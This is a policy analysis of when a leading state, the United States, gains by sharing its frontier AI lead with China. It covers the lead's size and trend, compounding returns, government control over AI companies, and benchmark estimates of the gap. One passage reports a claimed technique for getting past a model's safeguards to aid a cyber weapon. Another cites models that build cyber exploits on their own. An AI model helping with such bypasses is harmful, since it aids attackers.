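# When a leading state gains by sharing its AI lead: size, trend and compounding returns

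## The choice between holding an AI lead and sharing it on terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, the ones that can write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. The main contest to build them is between developers in the United States and in China. Whichever state has access to the best systems is the leader, and the state next behind it is the follower. In 2026 the leader is the United States. Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), put the American lead in May at "at least several months". (Anthropic is one of the leading American developers, so it has a commercial interest in how Washington treats Chinese rivals.)

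A leading state can hold its lead without making a deal, and either race ahead or use the spare months to slow down. Or it can share on terms, giving the follower technology, access or benefits in exchange for concessions that the leader can verify. The better choice for the leader depends on how large the lead is, whether it is growing or shrinking, and whether AI systems that do AI research turn a small head start into a large one.

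The US and Chinese governments have so far only begun to talk, and none of their agreements trades technology for restraint. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). By late November Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

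### How a frontier model is made

Today's leading AI systems use neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers train the network on examples instead of writing the knowledge in by hand. When the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths, which are called the model's weights. Training produces a very large file of these weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

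The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Finally, they connect it to tools and filters and release it. Most developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

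AI development depends on four inputs: compute (chips, data centres and electricity), data, algorithms and skilled people. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and unpublished ones are called algorithmic secrets. The inputs also help improve one another. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute, so a state with more chips will tend to find more of them. Anthropic bases much of its case for export controls on this link between compute and algorithms.

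Some parts of an AI lead are harder for a state to keep than others. Data centres stay where they are, and officials can at least try to count the chips that are shipped across borders. But an engineer can take a method abroad from memory, and model weights can be sent as a file. A rival may not even need the weights if it uses distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one to gain some of that model's ability. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale.

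### What a leader can share and what it can ask for

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and profits. A finer list is more useful for bargaining with a rival, mainly because the items differ so much in whether the leader can take them back.

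| What the leader shares | What the follower gains | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits such as money, medicines or energy technology | Part of the gains from AI, with little new AI ability | Future deliveries only |
| Use of models through an API | The work of a strong system, under the leader's eye | Yes, at any time |
| Safety research | Better ways to test and control its own systems | No |
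| Methods | More ability from the chips it already has | No |
| Weights | A working copy to run and modify | No |
| Compute | Capacity to run models, or to train them | Rented capacity yes, delivered chips hardly |
| A place in a joint project | A share in the next system, perhaps a say in its use | Partly, depending on who hosts the machines |

Most of these can be adjusted. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests that the United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, or narrow models for a single field such as healthcare. It could also limit the speed of access, or supply computing capacity that can run models but not train them. A joint project can also be set up in different ways. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches one in which the partners buy a computing cluster together and train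 a model on it. Users then reach the model either through a central API or through a licensed body in each country that holds a copy. Belfield has American allies in mind. If the partner were a rival, letting a body in its country hold a copy would amount to handing over the weights.

Justen also distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Justen admits that the line is blurry, since enough money, given irrevocably, is a form of power. It is still the most useful distinction available, because a leader can use it to judge what it is likely to have to give up in return for a large request. A follower might accept cheap API access in return for reporting accidents, but it seems unlikely to close its most advanced AI programme in return for something the leader could withdraw the next day.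 In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington must also be ready to threaten to restrict trade.

The largest request a leader can make in return for sharing is a halt to some kinds of AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. Accepting inspection is therefore partly a concession itself and partly what makes the other concessions worth having. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a US-China arms control scheme in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited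 clusters. A leader can also ask for less than a halt, such as an end to the theft of model weights, which Justen lists among the commitments worth trading for, or tighter security around whatever it shares.

### Gifts, sales and leaks

Sharing on terms means exchanging the technology for checkable concessions. A follower can also get the same technology in other ways, such as a gift, for which it gives nothing in return. Much of the writing on AI benefit-sharing is about gifts, or something close to them, and the main concern there is that poorer countries will wait too long for the gains.

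An open-market sale earns money for a company but sets no conditions on the buyer's conduct. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) contrasts spreading American technology through the market as fast as possible with using it as leverage, by having Washington make exports conditional. The conditions might concern AI itself, such as monitoring and incident reports, or unrelated matters, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations. The paper is mainly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A rival with its own frontier developers has more to hide from inspectors and more to lose by stopping, so those bargains are at best a loose guide to dealing with one.

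Diffusion is the follower's gain from the leader's knowledge by any route without a deal, including reading published papers, hiring away engineers, distilling models and stealing. It shrinks the lead and reduces what the leader can get in exchange for the rest. A deal only gives the follower something earlier than it would get it unaided, and a follower will give little for something that will arrive in a few months anyway. Clare and colleagues make a milder version of this point about benefit-sharing in general, which they say the ordinary spread of cheap and free models may make redundant.

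### Three conditions: size, trend and compounding

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. The simplest reading is a calendar lag, meaning the leader had the follower's present ability six months ago. Here are three paths the lag could take over the next few years, measured in months.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Halves every year | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
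| Doubles every year | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 at most |

If the lag kept doubling, the last entry would be 48 months, but a calendar lag cannot grow that fast. A follower that makes no progress for a year falls twelve months further behind, and it can fall behind faster only by losing ability it already had. Even the step from 12 to 24 requires the follower to make no progress. So anyone who predicts that a lead will keep doubling must be measuring something else, most likely the capability gap, the distance between the two sides' best systems on a common scale of ability.

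Gan, an economist, keeps these two measures apart and adds catch-up time: how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. In Gan's main example a follower six months behind needs twelve months, because most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and that supply dries up as the gap closes. (The twelve months is a scenario assumption and not a measurement.)

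The size of the lead matters first because it determines how long the leader can delay and stay ahead. With a six-month lead, it could spend three months on safety testing and still be in front. If the lead halves each year, only about three weeks of it remain after three years. Size also affects whether a bargain is possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of coming first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Roughly, a follower close behind still hopes to win, while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to gain by sharing.

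How much a leading state loses by waiting to share its AI lead depends on the lead's trend. The state can put off the decision for a year and lose little if its lead is stable, but if the lead halves every year, it will get less in return for sharing next year than it would this year.

The doubling case is the contentious one. Anthropic holds that talks on safety go best when the American advantage is large, which would favour building the lead first and bargaining later. But Justen argues that a state far enough ahead could break its promises with little consequence to itself, and a follower that foresees this may refuse every deal, even those it would otherwise want. Stafford and Trager's pact addresses part of this problem, because a follower that keeps receiving knowledge can still resume the race. Neither Anthropic's view nor the pact settles the matter, since Anthropic offers no model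 for its view and Stafford and Trager's result comes from a stylised one. Still, Justen's objection is serious enough that a leader should not assume that every month added to its lead improves its bargaining position.

Returns compound when better AI speeds up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating. This differs from trend, because a lead can shrink for years through diffusion and then grow once AI systems do most of the research. A lead that stays constant in time can also grow in capability. Gan's model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, with ability measured from 0 to 1. The leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only 3 more to finish. If a follower stays exactly six months behind on the same path, Gan's equations give a capability gap that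 starts at 0.06 and ends at about 0.71, a twelvefold rise. The parameters are illustrative, but the gap widens in a similar way on any path that accelerates this sharply. The leader's gain from such a wide gap depends on what it can do in the six months before the follower reaches the same point.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two competing economies over thousands of combinations of assumptions and finds two broad patterns. In one, imitation and slow investment erode the early lead. In the other, feedback widens the lead until the follower can no longer recover. That feedback can come from AI that improves AI, but also from learning through wide use or from profits that pay for more hardware. Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, so the results describe possibilities without estimating how likely they are. They do suggest that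 a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small. A follower that expects the lead to compound therefore has reason to bargain early, or to take hostile action instead.

### What "rational" means

A choice is rational for the leader if, given what it can know at the time, that choice serves its own aims, whatever they are, better than the other choices open to it. A game-theory report from RAND, an American research organisation, similarly treats the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks.

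Aims differ even within one company. In its May paper, Anthropic wanted democracies to be far enough ahead to write the rules. Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Given the same lead, a state that cares mostly about control will give up little of it in return for a rival's restraint, while one that fears a shared catastrophe will give up more. Gan gives each state one value for survival and another for strategic control, and concedes that there is no evidence for choosing either number.

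A rational choice is also not necessarily good for everyone. In Gan's set-up, both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. States also often fail to act rationally in pursuit of their own goals. Winter-Levy expected American export policy to result from a contest between chipmakers' lobbyists, foreign governments and security hawks, a process poorly suited to maximising any goal. The method therefore produces advice for a leader, and it predicts leaders' behaviour only to the extent that they follow such advice.

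An adviser would first ask whether the lead belongs to the state or to companies that may not do as it wishes. The adviser would then assess the lead's size, which parts of it rest on compute and talent, and how fast methods and weights leak. From these the adviser can work out whether the lead is widening or shrinking, and then test whether AI-driven research will make it compound. The adviser should wait until then to compare the value of keeping the lead with the value of a deal, find the sizes of lead at which both sides would accept a deal, and choose its terms and timing. Past technological leads provide a check on the whole procedure.

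## Establishing whether the lead belongs to a state or to its companies

Private companies train the models behind the American lead, keep the weights and decide most of what happens to them. They compete with each other as well as with China. An adviser told that "America is six months ahead" therefore has to ask how much of that lead the American government can use.

"AI lead" can mean three things. The firm lead is the gap between a country's best developer and its nearest domestic rival. The national lead is the gap between that developer and the best one in the follower country. The state-usable lead is the part of the national lead that the government itself can use, withhold or trade. Published estimates usually concern the national lead. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.*, for example, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China's top models trailed American ones by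 "several months or more".

### Three leads in one example

Suppose firm A is two months ahead of a domestic rival, B, and six months ahead of a foreign firm, C. For simplicity, assume all three improve at the same speed and learn nothing from each other. If A stopped today, perhaps to work on safety, C would need six months to catch up.

| Months after A stops | A's lead over B | National lead over C if B carries on | National lead over C if B stops too |
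|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

After two months, B overtakes A as the country's best firm, and the national lead then stays at four months however long A waits. So A has a strong commercial reason to pause for no more than two months, even though the country could pause for nearly six and still lead.

The same arithmetic limits what a government can promise. If it can stop A but not B, the frontier stands still for two months and then B moves it forward. In general:

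*deliverable halt = lead of the best domestic firm over the follower − lead of the best domestic firm that the government cannot stop*

The second term is zero if the government can stop every domestic firm that is ahead of the follower. Control over A alone gives 6 − 4 = 2 months, control over both gives 6, and control over B alone gives nothing because A continues. The formula also applies to withholding access from foreigners, since a user who loses A's model can switch to B's.

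Using the lead is easier, because one willing supplier is enough. A government that has quarrelled with A but buys from B still has systems four months ahead of C's. That lead may be somewhat shorter if B keeps its strongest models for internal use.

### Buying, and refusing to buy

A government's most ordinary power over a developer is its budget. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and by 6 March the Pentagon had declared Claude a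 supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court record.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as retaliation against a critic, while accepting that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably grant one.

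Neither ruling lets the Pentagon use Claude on the Pentagon's terms. In September the government won the right to go without one of the country's best models, which if anything shrinks the lead it can use. Anthropic said the March designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but it still had not given way. Other companies may be easier to pressure. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If that is correct, the government has more leverage over the rest of the industry than Anthropic's refusal suggests.

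### Cutting off foreign access

Export law also applies to firms that sell nothing to the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. It can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

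On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

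The two sides disagree about the reason for the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld very little, because a foreign user could get the same help from a competitor the order did not cover (B in the example).

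But the letter was much more effective than the Pentagon's blacklist at influencing the company. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (letter reported by Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks, according to DW.

The legal basis is weaker than the speed suggests. Export law applies most clearly to model weights. A Biden-era rule briefly put them on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Customers who use a model through an API never receive the weights, and export law has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online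 software as an export, though the House passed a bill in January to change that. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter targeted the models themselves, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

Companies' reliance on foreign staff is another limit. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights would shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worry officials and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. The R Street Institute, a think tank, goes further, arguing that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. That seems too strong for models that run on a company's own servers, since Anthropic cut off access in a single evening. The argument is much stronger for methods and copied weights, which nobody can withdraw by shutting off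 a server.

### Asking for restraint before release

No American statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

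Officials soon got more than the order provides for. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI first gave the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer, but went along with it. By 8 July the restrictions had ended, and a White House official denied that OpenAI had ever needed permission. Later that month CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use the newest models. The White House again denied that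 it approved releases.

So informal pressure can hold back a frontier model for a couple of weeks. It is hard to know how far this generalises. The Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's best products, which probably made a polite request harder for OpenAI to refuse, and OpenAI expected a broad release within weeks anyway. A request to stop for a year would be very different for a company with investors to repay.

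### Compulsion and nationalisation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. The Act works well for giving the government priority in buying something a company already sells, such as computing capacity. It is much less clear whether the Act could force a developer to remove safeguards or hand its methods to a foreign state.

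Nationalisation would settle the question of ownership. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, list it among the options open to states like the United States. But in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. The government would then face continuing costs, since by Chan's count the four largest American cloud and technology companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Employees could also resign after the government seized the chips and weights.

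### How far Beijing controls Chinese AI

Chan gives a mixed account of how far Beijing directs China's AI developers. Some companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AI with general human-level ability, while policymakers care more about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. State direction is most visible in chips, where Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to replace foreign suppliers. The government supports equipment makers, and the telecoms company Huawei coordinates much of the work.

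Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, along with detailed technical reports. American companies build on these models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. Open release attracts users, but it leaves the Chinese state with little to bargain with, because the state cannot withhold or sell a model that anyone can download.

Beijing could change that for future models by requiring developers to get a licence before they publish weights or send them abroad. Such a rule would be nearly the opposite of the American order in June, which blocked remote use of models whose weights had never left the company's servers. It would give Beijing a permission to grant or refuse in negotiations, which would matter most if China came to lead in some area of AI. While China is behind, it can mainly offer restraint, and the value of that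 offer depends on whether it can stop its own firms and prove that it has. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, credits China with considerable ability to direct companies and allocate land and power, but considers it badly suited to independent auditing and to honest disclosure of work with military links.

### Is there a national lead to trade?

Friedman sees the opposite weakness in the United States. *AI 2040*, a scenario the essay criticizes, recommends a US-China agreement that gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman objects that an American president cannot deliver such an agreement alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property claims, and treaties need the Senate's consent. Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that there is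 no American lead to trade, only the separate leads of several companies whose owners will defend them. The Pentagon dispute is good evidence for that view, since the government could not get even the contract terms it wanted.

Stafford and Trager apply their model of a technology race to private research as long as one state has better access to it than the other, for example through export controls or informal pressure. This assumption is much less demanding than ownership, but they argue that it is enough to speak of a gap between states. The events of June 2026 fit it fairly well. The Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic, the White House used informal pressure on OpenAI, and both companies complied within days.

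Preferential access seems to be enough for using a lead and, for short periods, for withholding it. It is even enough for some kinds of sharing. *The IAEA Solution* counts a state that merely refrains from export controls as transferring technology, so a government that owns none of the technology can still trade permission to export it. Once the government lifts a ban, companies that want the customers supply the technology. Friedman, despite scepticism about grand bargains, also lists conditional relief from export controls among the measures worth trying with China.

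No developer will give its algorithmic secrets to a foreign competitor just because the law allows it, so the government would have to pay or compel it to share them. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares knowledge each time it makes a new discovery, so the government would have to pay or compel developers repeatedly. A promised halt would be harder still to enforce, because it has to bind every domestic firm that is ahead of the follower.

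### The adviser's test

An adviser should run the test separately on each thing the state might use, withhold or offer:

1. Which domestic firms have it, and how far ahead of the follower is each one?
2. What would each firm have to do: sell, stop selling, stop developing, or hand something over?
3. Which power would make an unwilling firm do it, and has that power worked before?
4. Would the power survive a lawsuit and a change of government for as long as the deal is meant to run?

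A firm that fails the third or fourth question counts as one the government cannot control, and its lead is included in the subtraction. The answers for the United States in December 2026 are roughly as follows.

| Purpose | Whose cooperation it takes | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Use strong models | One willing supplier | Secure, though perhaps without the best firm |
| Withhold access | Every firm ahead of the follower | Fast in practice, on disputed legal ground |
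| Permit sales or API access | Firms that want the customers | Strong wherever a ban exists to lift |
| Hand over methods or weights | One firm, paid or compelled | Untested |
| Promise a long halt | Every firm ahead of the follower | Voluntary, with no statute behind it |

If the national lead is six months, the adviser might count four to six months for the government's own use, depending on which firms it has working relationships with. For a promised halt, the adviser should count close to zero until Congress gives the government power to enforce one, since a rival has little reason to make concessions in return for a promise that any one of several companies could break.

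## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ran from under two months to almost a year, sometimes for the same Chinese model. Much of the disagreement is about which abilities to measure, which tests to use, and whether to look backward or forward in time.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking gap is the calendar lag. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability while the leader keeps advancing. Catch-up time differs from both because it assumes that the leader stops. An analyst can work out the backward-looking gap from past test scores but has to forecast the forward-looking one.

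If both sides improve steadily on a common scale of ability, then:

*backward gap = difference in score ÷ leader's gain per year*

*forward gap = difference in score ÷ follower's gain per year*

Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, and the follower will reach the leader's current level in eight months.

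Real scores rise in steps, because developers release a new model only every few weeks or months. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 100 in January and another scoring 110 in July, and the follower releases one scoring 105 in September. The follower has passed the January model but not the July one, so its lag is between two and eight months. Drawing a straight line between the leader's two models gives an estimate of five months. The lag then grows by a month every month until the follower's next release, when it drops at once. Release timing also distorts the forward gap, since a follower that could match the leader in December but releases in February looks two months slower than it is.

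The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit trend lines through each country's best models. This smooths out the steps, though it can also hide a real change of pace. The analysis concerns Kimi K3, announced by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI in July 2026. Looking backward, the trend lines put China about six months behind. They also project that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of nine to 14 months. That forecast is shaky, partly because the score for Mythos Preview is itself an estimate.

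The forward gap can be measured once the follower reaches a capability the leader already had. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own testing. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. About five months later, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. This gap is much shorter than the eleven-month forecast, but it covers only one field, and two models can pass the same threshold without being equally good.

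### The main measurements

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data run to December 2025, and every model at the frontier until then was American.

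Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The gap between them is a fair stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Open models were three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months, or 8 points on the index, between January and May 2026. Epoch counts an open model as caught up when it is not significantly worse than the closed one. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the four months to six.

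The US government makes its own measurements. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese frontier models, as NIST, its parent agency, explains. CAISI's method comes from school testing, with models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

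*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber, software and mathematics. The model scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged the Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

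The company with the best Chinese model keeps changing. In November 2025 CAISI ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking first among Chinese models, but by the following summer DeepSeek and Z.ai had each overtaken it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. A month later, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, which put Moonshot ahead again in at least that field. An adviser should therefore compare the leader with the best of several Chinese firms, because one company's bad year is weak evidence of the national gap.

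Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. In one network, a model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that recent open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

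Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures GLM-5.3, the newest of these models, with a cyber version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and its score matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Other measurements make the gap look almost negligible. Stanford HAI's widely cited *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and China's Dola-Seed 2.0 scored 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7%, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). The gap had been more than 300 points in May 2023, and Stanford's summary concluded that China had "nearly erased" the American lead, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *China has ‘nearly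 erased’ America’s lead in AI*.

Similar verdicts followed in the autumn. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that China was two to three months behind. (China Daily is state-owned.)

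### Why one model can be both two and eight months behind

The choice of yardstick matters even when everyone is looking at the same model.

| Chinese model, 2026 | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests, two of them not public | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, all fields | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 |
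| GLM-5.2 | AISI's long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, from scaling01 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, from scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Preference votes produce small gaps because people mostly ask questions that both models can answer well, so votes often depend on clarity and style. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The "2.7%" means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the same gap would be 1.6%. Converting such a percentage into months would also require knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

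The Artificial Analysis index is a popular ranking from a model-testing company. scaling01 calculates that 58% of its weight goes to work by AI agents and short coding problems, and concludes that the index measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general ability. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

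Easy tests also hide differences between models, because strong models all score near the maximum. On the three school-level mathematics tests that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 averages 97.3% and Mythos Preview 97.4%. But on PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. A simple average of many tests will therefore make the gap look smaller as more of them become too easy.

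PortBench is also private, so developers cannot tune their models to it. Tuning to public tests seems to explain a good part of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model was 5 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but 16 points behind on PortBench. Epoch AI also notes evidence that open models do worse on private tests. Outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

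Tuning is probably not the full explanation, though. The AI newsletter post *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026) describes a suspicion that Chinese models could not be as good as they looked. Yet AI researchers were still choosing GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

Cost can also change the ranking. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A user with a fixed budget could therefore find the Chinese models much closer to the frontier than their scores suggest. The advantage was less clear when CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. These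 are also list prices, which a company can set below its costs.

Even a good measure leaves a wide margin of error. scaling01 scores Kimi K3 at 155.5 on Epoch's index, with a likely range of 153.9 to 158.2. By Epoch AI's figures, the bottom of that range roughly matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top roughly matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The uncertainty in this one score means Kimi K3 could be anywhere from three to seven months behind.

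The hard and private tests are the better guide for a bargain over dangerous abilities or AI research, and they mostly show a lag of four to eight months. Preference votes are more useful for predicting which country's models customers will buy.

### What public scores leave out

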